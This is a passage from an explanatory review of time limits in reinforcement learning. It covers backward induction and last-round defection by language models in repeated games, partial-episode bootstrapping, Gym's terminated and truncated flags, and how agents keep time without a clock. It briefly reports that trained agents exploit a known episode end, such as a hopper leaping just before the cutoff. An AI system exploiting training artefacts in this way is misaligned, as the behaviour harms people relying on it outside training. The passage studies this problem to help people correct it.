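The hopper and the driver take risks for different reasons. The hopper leaps because the episode will end before a fall can reduce its reward. The driver can lose its whole reward by crashing even on the last step, but it takes the risk because it is no longer likely to reach the exit by waiting.

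### Defection in the last round

A known end can also undermine cooperation between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a common set of payoffs in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

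Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Backward induction starts with the last one:

- In round 10, there is no future to protect. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each.
- In round 9, both players can foresee that round 10 will bring them 1 each whatever they do now. This adds 1 to every payoff, so defecting leads to 6 instead of 4 or 2 instead of 1. Both defect again.
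- The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every round before it. Each player ends up with 10 points, although they could have had 30 each by cooperating throughout.

Cooperation can be rational if there is no known last round. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-\delta)$ on average, while defecting from the start earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperation is at least as good if $\delta$ is 0.5 or more. With a fixed limit, no rounds remain after the last one, so defection is rational in that round and, by the reasoning above, in every earlier round.

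Many people find it odd that both players should defect from the start, and game theorists often call this conclusion the backward induction paradox. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises the question of what a player should conclude if the opponent cooperates in round 1. Backward induction assumes that each player expects the other to follow it, so a cooperative first move is evidence that the opponent is not following it. The player may then do better by cooperating for a while and defecting only near the end.

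### Language models that know the number of rounds

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested whether knowing when a game will end changes how language models play. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7, the rules of an earlier experiment with human players. In one condition, the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds (1, 2 or 4). In the other, it gave the probability (0, 0.5 or 0.75) that the game would continue after each round, which gives games of the same average lengths. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

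| Average number of rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, fixed number of rounds | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Language models, random end | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Humans, fixed number of rounds | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| Humans, random end | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |

The models cooperated more when the end was random, as theory predicts, but the first column casts doubt on the explanation. A game that continues with probability 0 lasts one round, so both conditions in that column describe the same game. Human players treated them almost identically, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded to wording about the future rather than to the actual chance of another round.

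In the four-round comparison, almost all of the average increase in cooperation came from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 31% of the time with a fixed end and 99% with a random one, and Claude 3.7 went from 41% to 66%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less when the end was random, and the other two models hardly cooperated in either condition.

A model that reasons backwards from the end should at least stop cooperating in the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes for this in a public goods game, where four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed. But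 when the prompt marked the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

Some newer models do cooperate less in the last round. Affonso told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Teo suggests that backward induction may emerge only in models larger than the ones in his study. Size may be part of the explanation, but the difference between Gemini and Claude suggests that training matters too. Affonso did not include a condition with an unknown end. The largest models also played each setting only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

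*Coopshift* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled comparison, in which models received the same record of earlier play and made a single decision. One version of the prompt presented the decision as final. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, added that actions would be visible in future rounds, and asked the model to maximise its long-run points. The second version increased cooperation in a shared-resource game but reduced it in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum of money. In a public goods game, average cooperation barely changed because a rise at one stage of the models' training offset a fall at a later stage. Since the prompts differed in several ways, the results do not isolate the effect of knowing that the game is about to end.

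### Memorising a sequence of actions

One objection to giving an agent a clock is that the agent may ignore everything else. Pardo and colleagues note that if a task always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, the best policy can depend on time alone. A hopper could learn a list of 1,000 torque settings and play them back in order. Engineers call this policy open-loop because it does not respond to the hopper's actual state. A small push would probably make the hopper fall, because it would keep following the list.

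Pardo and colleagues mention this mainly as an advantage, since open-loop policies can be easier to learn. But it also makes the results on the 19 tasks harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from easier learning rather than removing the aliasing. The pendulum's value estimates support their explanation better, since the agent without a clock made exactly the error that aliasing would cause.

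Designers can make memorising a list of actions fail by varying the starting state, because the same list would have to work from many different postures. Random forces during the episode have a similar effect. Varying the time limit also helps if the agent sees the remaining time. With 200 steps left, one hopper may be starting from rest while another is already running at full speed, and no single action suits both. Designers can test the trained agent by changing its clock or pushing it mid-episode.

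A more cautious approach is to show the clock only to the value function. PPO uses the value function during training but does not need it afterwards, so the value estimates can be accurate while the policy still can't choose actions by the clock. The drawback is that the policy also can't learn behaviour that requires knowing the time, such as the hopper's leap or the driver's late overtaking.

### When the task does not really end

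The leap is useful only if the episode really ends. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the simulation continued past step 300, the hopper would fall. A robot that is meant to keep moving would have learned to use the clock to do something harmful at a moment that has no meaning outside training.

Hiding the clock may not solve the problem. An agent that can infer the time from memory or distance may still learn to leap near the end. Otherwise the aliasing returns, because the agent can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left. Freezing the clock after training is also risky. In training, the hopper sees "300 steps left" only at the start of an episode, before it is running, so the combination of full speed and a clock stuck at 300 would be unfamiliar.

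Random limits are more reliable, provided that the chance of ending is the same at every step. If each step has a 1 in 300 chance of being the last, the running hopper in the example above can always expect about 300 more steps, worth about 1,200 in reward. A lunge would gain at most 20 and lose more than 1,100 on average, so it is never worthwhile. The aliasing disappears too. *AI4GCC* (2023), a paper on learning with several agents, also suggests random episode lengths, to keep agents from defecting as a fixed end approaches.

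Language models in one experiment behaved much as this suggestion would predict, although their game had a fixed length. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs described above. They could see the current round number but not how many rounds were left. They could also exchange messages, which may have helped them cooperate. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The first version of the paper compared this with the theoretical prediction for a game with a known end, but a later version withdrew the comparison because the models did not know when the game would end.

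However, models do not always respond to a random end as theory predicts. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that each round would be the last from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. At 75%, Google's Gemini always defected, which fits the theory, while OpenAI's model always cooperated.

Random limits also make some episodes very short and others very long, so scores are harder to compare. If the task has no natural end, the designer can instead keep the fixed limit and change the update on the last step to include the rewards the agent would have collected after the limit.

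## Training an agent to ignore the time limit

Suppose a designer wants to train a hopping robot to keep going indefinitely, and ends each practice run after 300 steps solely to restart the robot from a new position. When the limit cuts off a run, the robot is often still upright and could have gone on collecting reward. The algorithm never observes that reward, but its value function, which predicts future reward, can estimate it. Pardo and colleagues proposed using this estimate in place of the missing rewards, and called the method partial-episode bootstrapping.

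### The update at the cut

The agent has no clock, and its one-step target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

This differs from the usual target only on the last step before the limit, where the usual target is $r$ alone. That target gives zero future value both to a hopper that has just fallen over and to one that was running well when time ran out.

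Pardo and colleagues also write the value of a state as a sum of two parts:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s \,\big]$$

The first part is the discounted reward the agent collects before the limit, and the second is the discounted value of the state $S_T$ in which the limit stops it. The motionless hopper earns 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the two parts are 63.4 and 36.6 when 100 steps are left, and 9.6 and 90.4 when ten are left. They always add up to 100, the value of standing still forever.

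PPO does not use the one-step target. It scores each action by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the one-step error, the amount by which a step turned out better or worse than the value function predicted. It then passes a share of each error back to earlier actions. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for this kind of calculation, gives the two kinds of ending separate flags. In terms of the target $y$ above, the score $A_t$ of the action at step $t$ is

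$$A_t = \big[\,y_t - v(s_t)\,\big] + c_t\,\lambda\gamma\,A_{t+1}$$

The term in brackets is the one-step error, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far errors carry back to earlier steps. The switch $c_t$ is 0 when an episode ends, whether by termination or by the time limit, and 1 otherwise. It stops errors from carrying back across the end of an episode, because the next recorded step belongs to a different run. Only a termination also removes the value of the next state from $y_t$.

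Suppose the value function has correctly learned 100 for the motionless hopper. At the time limit, the one-step error is $1 + 99 - 100 = 0$, as it should be. If the program treats the limit as a termination, the error is $1 - 100 = -99$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, this error changes the advantage estimate by −93 for the action one step earlier, −54 for the action ten steps earlier and about −5 for the action fifty steps earlier.

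PPO already handles a similar cutoff correctly. It collects experience in pieces of fixed length, often 128 steps, and when a piece ends mid-episode, it bootstraps from the next state. Partial-episode bootstrapping does the same at the time limit, except that the environment then resets.

### How large the error is

The motionless hopper also shows how much is at stake. The earlier calculation for an agent without a clock, which gave an estimate of 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps, works for any limit $T$ that the program treats as a termination:

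$$v = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma\,(1 - 1/T)}$$

| Time limit $T$ | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 34 | 50 | 75 | 91 | 100 |
| Learned value, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 48 | 91 | 231 | 500 | 1,000 |

The value estimate of 91 was too high near the end of the episode when the limit was part of the task. If the task has no limit, the same estimate is 9 too low at every step. This error grows when the designer shortens the episodes to get more resets, or raises $\gamma$ to give later rewards more weight.

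An error like this can change what the agent does. Suppose the hopper can make a lunge that earns 60 immediately but ends in a fall. Standing still is worth 100, so it is the better choice. But if the agent was trained with a 100-step limit treated as a termination, it has learned that standing still is worth only 50, so it prefers the lunge.

### Short practice and long tests

Pardo and colleagues kept the three-step episodes in the gridworld with two goals and changed only the update at the limit. The Q-learning agent then learned to head for the larger goal every time, which is the best policy when there is no limit. A cell four moves from that goal has a value of 44.6, compared with 12.0 for the agent that treated the limit as an end. Even an agent next to the smaller goal, which is worth 19 from there, does better to walk to the larger one if that is at most 23 moves away.

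No training episode lasted more than three moves. An episode that starts four moves from the goal stops one move short, and its last update uses the value that the agent learned in other episodes for the cell where it stopped. Bootstrapping in this way combines short pieces of experience into routes that the agent has never completed in a single episode.

Pardo and colleagues then tried PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten runs of each version. They cut off training episodes after 300 steps and let test episodes run for up to a million. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed ordinary PPO. They also trained ordinary PPO with the default limit of 1,000 steps for comparison, and concluded that short training episodes were enough. In their introduction, they report that the Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about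 two hours. They give its training limit there as 200 steps, but the limit of 300 comes from their description of the experiment, so it is the one that applies to the published comparison.

The scores in that comparison are discounted, which limits what they show about endurance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a steady reward, everything after step 1,000 contributes less than 0.005% of the total, so a hopper that falls at step 1,000 gets practically the same score as one that hops for two hours. The evidence for the two hours therefore comes from the researchers' report of what the hopper did, not from the learning curves.

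A third task does not have this weakness, because its score is the number of targets reached. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. When the cube arrives, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the target jumps to a new place. Nothing in the task ends an episode. Practice episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than ordinary PPO. Both agents used the same exploration bonus, which Pardo and colleagues had found worked best for each. Ordinary PPO probably did worse because, with ordinary updates and 50-step episodes, the agent gains little from leaving the ball well placed for the next target.

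Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) provide independent support in *Learning to Locomote*, where they call the method the "infinite bootstrap" trick. They tested it in a different physics simulator and with TD3, which, unlike PPO, learns from stored experience. It significantly improved performance, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the time limit more often than the others.

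### Why old experience goes bad

Algorithms such as TD3 keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. In 2017, Zhang and Sutton reported that a buffer of the wrong size can seriously slow learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that time limits were part of the cause, because stored records of cut-offs go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) repeats one of Zhang and Sutton's experiments, a gridworld with a fixed start and a fixed goal. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step and takes a random action 10% of the time, and an episode stops after 200 steps. Averaged over 30 runs, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated quickly as the replay buffer grew, which matched Zhang and Sutton's result. When the agent bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned much faster, and the size of the buffer made almost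 no difference.

The penalty of −1 per step helps explain why the damage was so severe. Without discounting, a cell thirty moves from the goal has a true value of −30. If the time limit ends an episode there, ordinary Q-learning stores the last step with a target of −1, as though the goal had been one move away. The agent treats this false ending as success and is drawn towards the wrong cells, whereas the hopper treats a false ending as a fall. A small buffer soon discards the stored step, but a large one can keep replaying it long after the agent's value estimates have improved. If the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, the step's target is instead $-1 + v(s')$, and the algorithm uses its current estimate of $v(s')$ each time it replays the step.

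This test used one small grid and a table of values, so it doesn't settle how much of the trouble neural-network agents have with large buffers comes from time limits.

### One flag for two endings

Implementing the method takes a one-line code change if the program has access to the reason the episode ended, but for years most programs did not use that information. In Gym, the OpenAI library that Gymnasium descends from, each step returned an observation, a reward, a flag called `done` and a dictionary of extra information. The flag was true whenever the environment needed a reset, whether the hopper had fallen or the time was up. The dictionary included the reason, under `TimeLimit.truncated`, but many programmers didn't know about it. They multiplied the value of the next state by `(1 - done)`, which sets it to zero in both cases.

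In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Only one, from Google's TensorFlow Agents, handled both true ends and time limits correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed an interface in which each step returns a discount factor instead of `done`. The factor is zero at a true end, so multiplying the next state's estimated value by it gives the right target.

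Since version 0.26, Gym and then Gymnasium have returned two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and the correct multiplier is `(1 - terminated)`. The developers considered and rejected an integer code and a modified `done` that also gave the reason the episode ended, because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake and no error message. Returning five values instead of four makes an old program fail at once, so somebody has to look at it. They rejected Google's design partly for the same reason and partly because they wanted the library to describe environments and leave the learning method to its users.

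A programmer can still reintroduce the mistake with one line of code. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* gives a "simple migration" that merges the flags again, with `done = terminated or truncated`, and describes it as adequate for many cases. The merged flag correctly shows when to reset the environment, but a program that also uses it to compute targets will again treat time limits as terminal states. The guide then gives a better version that keeps the flags separate.

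### Automatic resets

Correct flags are not enough if the program looks up the value of the wrong state. To save time, researchers usually run many copies of an environment in parallel. The copies end their episodes at different moments, and each has to start again while the others carry on. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes the three ways in which Gymnasium can handle this:

- In next-step mode, the default, the program receives the final observation as usual and the copy resets on the following call. That call yields a false step, which seems to lead from the end of one episode to the start of the next. The program has to leave it out.
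- In same-step mode, the copy resets at once, and the program receives the first observation of the new episode. The real final observation is in a separate place, called `final_obs`.
- In disabled mode, the program resets the copies itself. This is closest to ordinary code but can be slower.

The modes need different numbers of calls per episode, so a training program has to be written for one of them. A program written for next-step mode can bootstrap from the start of the next episode if it runs in same-step mode. If the last state of a running hopper is worth 400 and a standing start is worth 300, the program uses 300 instead of 400. This error is smaller than the error from using zero, and much harder to notice.

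Zehnder similarly notes that when GAE is computed over a buffer of consecutive episodes, the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so the caller has to supply the correct one. Errors of this kind produce plausible numbers instead of crashes, so Zehnder compares every routine with a slower reference version.

Implementations of the same algorithm can also use different time limits. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three beat human scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better implementations gave consistent training curves once the researchers explicitly set the maximum episode length to 108,000 frames. Most of the gap between the better and worse implementations had other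 causes, but an unstated time limit can still affect a comparison between algorithms.

### How papers of 2026 treat the cut

Bootstrapping at a time limit is now standard. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the difference between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field, and says that most code from before 2022 ignores it. That ranking is a matter of judgement, since other details, such as observation scaling, also matter a great deal. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, bootstrap at time limits but not at true ends, which they describe as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

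Their own method adds cases in between. When a simulated walker exceeds a limit on, say, joint torque, they multiply both the reward and the value of the next state by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The step counts in full if $\alpha$ is 1 and has the same effect on future reward as a fall if $\alpha$ is 0, although the simulation carries on.

The same question arises when researchers judge a finished policy from recordings. A robot arm that has not yet placed an object when time runs out may be failing or only slow. Counting every time-out as a failure therefore makes the policy look worse than it is, an error that *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls truncation bias. The paper proposes computing a value function from part of the recordings, using it to revise the pessimistic scores of the timed-out episodes, and then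 computing the value function again. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies the bootstrapped target to runs that a human supervisor stops.

Bootstrapping needs a value function that has already learned something. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* trains the value function from complete returns before PPO starts, so it has no such function to bootstrap from. Instead, it lets practice runs continue past the nominal time limit until the rewards left out of the return are too small to matter. The longer runs reduced the total number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4% on average across 15 simulated tasks.

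### When the estimate at the cut is wrong

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces unseen rewards with a prediction, and Pardo and colleagues note that the prediction has to be reliable. The agent takes no action in the last state of an episode, so no update starts from that state. Its value has to be learned from other episodes that passed through the same state, or a similar one, and continued.

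Sometimes there are no such episodes. Suppose every run starts in the same cell of a large grid and reaches new territory just as the time runs out. If the table of values started at zero, the entry for that last cell is still zero, so bootstrapping from it gives the same target as a termination would. A neural network will produce some other number, which may be too high or too low. If it is 50 too high, it raises the estimate one step earlier by 49.5 and the estimate a hundred steps earlier by about 18.

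Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that some episodes begin where others end. Hopper is also a favourable case because hopping is repetitive, so the posture at step 300 looks much like the posture at step 150, and the observation leaves out the distance covered. Swimmer would be a harder test because its joint angle drifted to −50 radians in the experiments without resets, and a short episode never comes near such values.

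The same caution applies to other outside interruptions. The Farama Foundation counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation if the boundary is only a physical restriction and not part of the task. But if every run stops at the boundary, the agent never learns what lies beyond it, so the value it uses there is a guess.

The method also needs either a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 or a task that is sure to end by itself, as a maze does once the agent can find the exit. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is 1, the motionless hopper's target is always $1 + v$, so the value estimate grows forever.

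### Choosing between a clock and bootstrapping

If the deadline is real, an agent that bootstraps past it learns the wrong policy. In the Last Moment problem, the agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1, but then loses 1 on every later step. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that ignores the limit values the jump at $1 - 99 = -98$, so it never jumps and scores 0, although a jump on the last step would have earned 1. The driver in the queue of cars would always wait, because waiting is the better way to reach the exit when there is no deadline, and would almost never get there when time was short.

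So the choice depends on whether the agent's score really stops at the limit:

| What the limit is for | What the agent receives | Target on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the task | Observation and remaining time | $r$ |
| Convenience in training | Observation only | $r + \gamma\,v(s')$ |
| Practice runs shorter than a real deadline | Observation and time to the real deadline | $r + \gamma\,v(s',\ \text{time still left})$ |

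The last row covers cases such as a 5,000-step race that the agent practises in stretches of 500 steps. The clock then has to count down to the end of the race, and the stretches should start at different points in the race.

Showing the agent a countdown to the training limit does not work well if the designer also bootstraps at that limit. The last target then depends on the value of a state with zero steps left. Every episode ends when the countdown reaches zero, so no update ever starts from such a state, even if the starting positions vary.

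### A world without the limit

Without a clock, an agent that treats a training time limit as a termination learns values as if the episode might end at any step. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learns values as if there were no limit. At step 299 of a 300-step episode, the value estimate for the motionless hopper is still 100, the same as at the start, although the hopper will collect only one more reward before the reset. That estimate is correct for the intended task, and the designer has deliberately given up accurately predicting the reward left in the current episode.

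This agent shows no awareness of time when only the number of steps left is changed, and a better memory would not change that. Its targets for a given posture are the same early or late in the episode, so counting the steps accurately would not improve its predictions. An agent whose targets depend on the time limit can benefit from counting steps, even if its observations don't include the time.

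## How agents keep time when no clock is provided

Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without a clock could measure elapsed time itself from the start of the episode if the time limit never varies. Most of the evidence on timing without a clock, however, concerns interval timing, in which an agent measures the gap between two events within an episode, such as two flashes on a screen. These experiments are still relevant because an agent tracking its time limit would also need something that changes predictably with time and a policy or value function that uses it.

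### Reproducing the gap between two flashes

Deverett and colleagues adapted their two-flash task from experiments with people and monkeys. Each trial starts when the agent fixes its gaze on a cross in the middle of a simulated screen. The first flash is red and the second yellow. The gap between them, which the agent has to reproduce before looking at the target, is a random multiple of 10 frames, from 10 to 100, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. If $t_s$ is the gap and $t_p$ is the agent's wait, the agent gets a reward when

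$$|t_p - t_s| < \gamma_s\,(\alpha + \beta t_s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the basic tolerance in frames, $\beta$ allows a larger error on longer gaps, and $\gamma_s$ is a difficulty factor, not the discount factor. The researchers usually set $\beta$ to zero, so the tolerance did not depend on the length of the gap. They used $\gamma_s$ to tighten the tolerance within each episode as the agent earned rewards.

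The recurrent agent, which used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 128 units, learned to match all ten gaps almost perfectly. It also reproduced gaps that were not in its training, some between the familiar ones and some beyond their range, which suggests it had not simply memorised ten separate waits.

The agent's memory activity suggests how it reproduces the gap between two flashes. Deverett and colleagues measured this activity by the first principal component of the 128 memory units, the weighted combination that captures the most variation. It rose between the flashes and fell during the wait that followed. After a longer gap it had risen higher, so it took longer to fall. An agent that works this way doesn't need to store the duration as a number. It only has to move its gaze when the activity returns to its starting level, which would explain why it had no trouble with gaps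 of unfamiliar length.

One variant of the agent had an LSTM with random weights that were never trained. It learned the task as well as the ordinary agent. Its other layers, which process the image and produce the policy and value estimate, were still trained. Even in a random recurrent network, a flash causes activity that changes from one step to the next, and the trained layers can apparently learn to work out the elapsed time from it. So a network does not need a purpose-built timer in its memory, and a signal that varies with time is not proof that training produced it.

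### Timing by moving the gaze

The memoryless agent in the same experiment used the position of its gaze as a clock. The recurrent agent held its gaze near the centre of the screen between the flashes, but the memoryless one moved its gaze along its usual route after the red flash. When the yellow flash appeared, it switched to a second route that led to the target. When the gap between the flashes was longer, its gaze had travelled further along the first route, and the second route was longer.

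Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biologists' term for animals coordinating by leaving traces in their surroundings. They compare it to a 2015 experiment in which rats learned to time an interval by performing a fixed series of movements that took about that long.

The memoryless agent also made errors much like people's. Its waits were more variable than the recurrent agent's, and were too long after the shortest gaps and too short after the longest ones. Their spread grew roughly as the gap to the power of 0.7, whereas in people and animals it tends to grow in direct proportion to the gap (a power of 1).

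The researchers fitted the agent's waits to a model from studies of human and monkey timing. In this model, the subject measures the gap with some noise, adjusts the measurement based on the gaps it expects, and waits with more noise. The adjustment explains the pull towards the middle. If no gap is ever longer than 100 frames, a measurement of 105 is probably an overestimate of a gap of 100 or 90. The fit was approximate, and the researchers caution that different settings of such models can explain the same data. The similar errors are therefore weak evidence that the agent and people time intervals in the same way.

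The memoryless agent was also more sensitive to the training setup. The algorithm normally learned from stretches of 100 frames. Dividing each stretch into ten chunks of ten frames to calculate the reward-based updates made the memoryless agent perform much worse but did not affect the recurrent agent.

### Waiting for soup

Pednekar and colleagues designed the tasks in Chronocooked so that neither the observations nor the reward reveals the time. In the basic oven task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, waits, collects the soup and delivers it for a reward of 1. The cooking time ranges from 4 to 24 steps across versions of the task, and the oven doesn't signal when the soup is ready. Trying to take the soup too early has no effect and no penalty. An agent can therefore try the oven at every step until the soup comes out, which is an optimal policy for any cooking time and requires no timing.

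To distinguish this policy from real waiting, the researchers record the "first oven check", which is the reading on the hidden timer when the agent begins the unbroken run of attempts that ends with it getting the soup. Suppose the soup takes 12 steps. An agent that tries constantly from the start scores 0. One that tries once at step 5, leaves, and tries continuously from step 10 scores 10. A score close to 12 suggests that the agent has learned how long the soup takes, although nothing rewarded it for learning this.

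An agent could also time its wait by performing a fixed routine, such as stepping up and down, so the researchers counted how many different sequences of actions each agent used while waiting. Repeating a single sequence suggests that the agent is timing by movement, while using many different ones is indirect evidence that it keeps time internally.

The experiment compared three types of network: a convolutional network (CNN) with no memory, an LSTM, and a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), which is closer to models of biological neurons. The two recurrent types had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. The agents with 125 or 256 units used many different sequences and waited longer for soup that took longer to cook. The LSTM's first checks were generally closer to the true cooking time than the CTRNN's. The CNN's first checks were close to time zero for every cooking time, so it kept trying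 the oven without waiting.

A second task does require timing. The oven runs for either a short or a long time before showing that the soup is ready, and the agent must deliver the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent learned to deliver soup at all and, among those, the percentage in which it also learned to choose the correct counter.

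| Agent | Learned to deliver soup (%) | Of those, sorted the durations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, no memory | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4 | 75.0 |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100.0 | 97.9 |

The smallest networks' perfect scores come from the few runs that delivered soup. The researchers also tested durations between the short and the long one, which the agents had not encountered in training. Like people, the larger recurrent agents shifted gradually from the short counter to the long one as the duration increased, while the few successful CNN runs switched abruptly.

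Timing several things at once was much harder. In another task, several ovens started at different times, and the agent had to sort the soup from each one. The recurrent agents with 125 or 256 units succeeded about 79% of the time with two ovens and about 25% with three. An agent that timed both its episode and something within it would face a similar problem, since the two timers would have different starting points.

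### Why one memoryless agent could tell the time and the other could not

Deverett's memoryless agent reproduced intervals well, while the one in the kitchen almost never learned to sort them. Pednekar and colleagues attribute the earlier success to temporal-difference learning, which updates one value estimate from the next, and conclude from their own results that it is not enough by itself. The gaze recordings suggest instead that the learning algorithm shaped the path of the agent's gaze, and that the gaze's position stored the time during each trial. A memoryless agent has to store the time somewhere outside its network, and it has much less opportunity to do so in the kitchen than on the screen.

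The kitchen has at most 15 cells, and some may be out of bounds. A memoryless agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way starts repeating itself as soon as it returns to a cell. While the oven is on, it can therefore distinguish at most as many moments as there are cells it can stand in. If it also picks up the soup from the same cell after a short wait and a long one, its observations are identical from then on, so it cannot tell which counter is right. The agent avoids this second problem on the screen because its gaze continues directly from wherever it was when the second flash appeared.

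Another Chronocooked result fits this explanation. In one version of the oven task, the agent gets the full reward only if it takes the soup out within a window around the right time. The CNN could do this, and one of its runs succeeded even with no margin for error. The agent has nothing to remember after taking out the soup, because the moment it does so is its answer. Pednekar and colleagues did not test the bottleneck explanation. One test would be to let the agent collect the soup from two different sides of the oven.

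Two other differences probably contributed. The basic oven task gave the CNN no incentive to time anything, so its first-check scores of zero don't show that it couldn't. It also had much less training than Deverett's agent. The kitchen agents trained for 900,000 to 1.75 million steps, depending on the task. In Deverett's experiment, 200 copies of the agent collected experience in parallel, and a single copy completed 60,000 trials, or several million frames, after the initial phase of training.

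### Time cells and ramping cells

Neuroscientists have found two kinds of brain cell whose activity tracks elapsed time. Time cells each fire at a particular moment after an event, so a group of them covers an interval in sequence. Ramping cells become steadily more or less active. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for both kinds in agents with 128 recurrent units, and trained 50 agents on each of two tasks. In the first, the agent received two stimuli that lasted between 10 and 40 seconds and had to choose the longer one. In the second, which requires memory but not timing, it received one of two stimuli and, after a delay, had to choose the other.

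The researchers counted a unit as a time cell if its average activity carried significantly more information about time than shuffled data did, and as a ramping cell if its average activity rose or fell in a nearly straight line. Either pattern also had to be consistent from trial to trial, and a unit could qualify as both. Both kinds appeared in both tasks, but ramping cells were more common when the agent had to compare durations.

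In untrained networks, almost every unit met the definition of a time cell. A recurrent network's activity changes after an input even without training, and many of these changes are regular enough to meet that definition. Ramping cells appeared only after training.

The ramping cells developed in a task that requires no timing, but the agent still had to learn a value function. As the reward gets closer during the delay, its discounted value rises. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 when it is 40 steps away and 0.91 when it is 10 steps away. A network can estimate this rising value correctly only if something in its input or memory changes during the delay.

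To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues gave the policy and the value function separate recurrent networks. Many of these agents failed to learn the memory task. In those that succeeded, the value network had many ramping cells, while the units in the policy network oscillated and hardly any ramped. Lin and colleagues note that an agent needs its value estimates only while it is learning. An agent's value network might therefore track the time left in an episode while its policy, which chooses the actions, does not use that information.

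They also tried the memory task in a small arena where the agent could walk around during the delay. Some units again looked like time cells, but in a statistical analysis they carried significant information only about the agent's location. A unit active 20 steps into the delay may be responding to the spot the agent usually reaches by then, just as a hopper's distance from the start can indicate the number of steps.

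### Rhythms and rotating states

Recurrent networks can also keep time without steady ramps. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. It gained 1 point for each correct mark and lost 1 for each wrong or missed one. Each episode lasted 20 frames, so the best possible score was 5.

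The agent learned the task, and its LSTM units oscillated with a period of four steps. The oscillations were strongest in the units that most influenced the decision to mark a frame. In another version, the agent had to wait for a red frame before it started marking, and the strong four-step rhythm also began only after that frame appeared.

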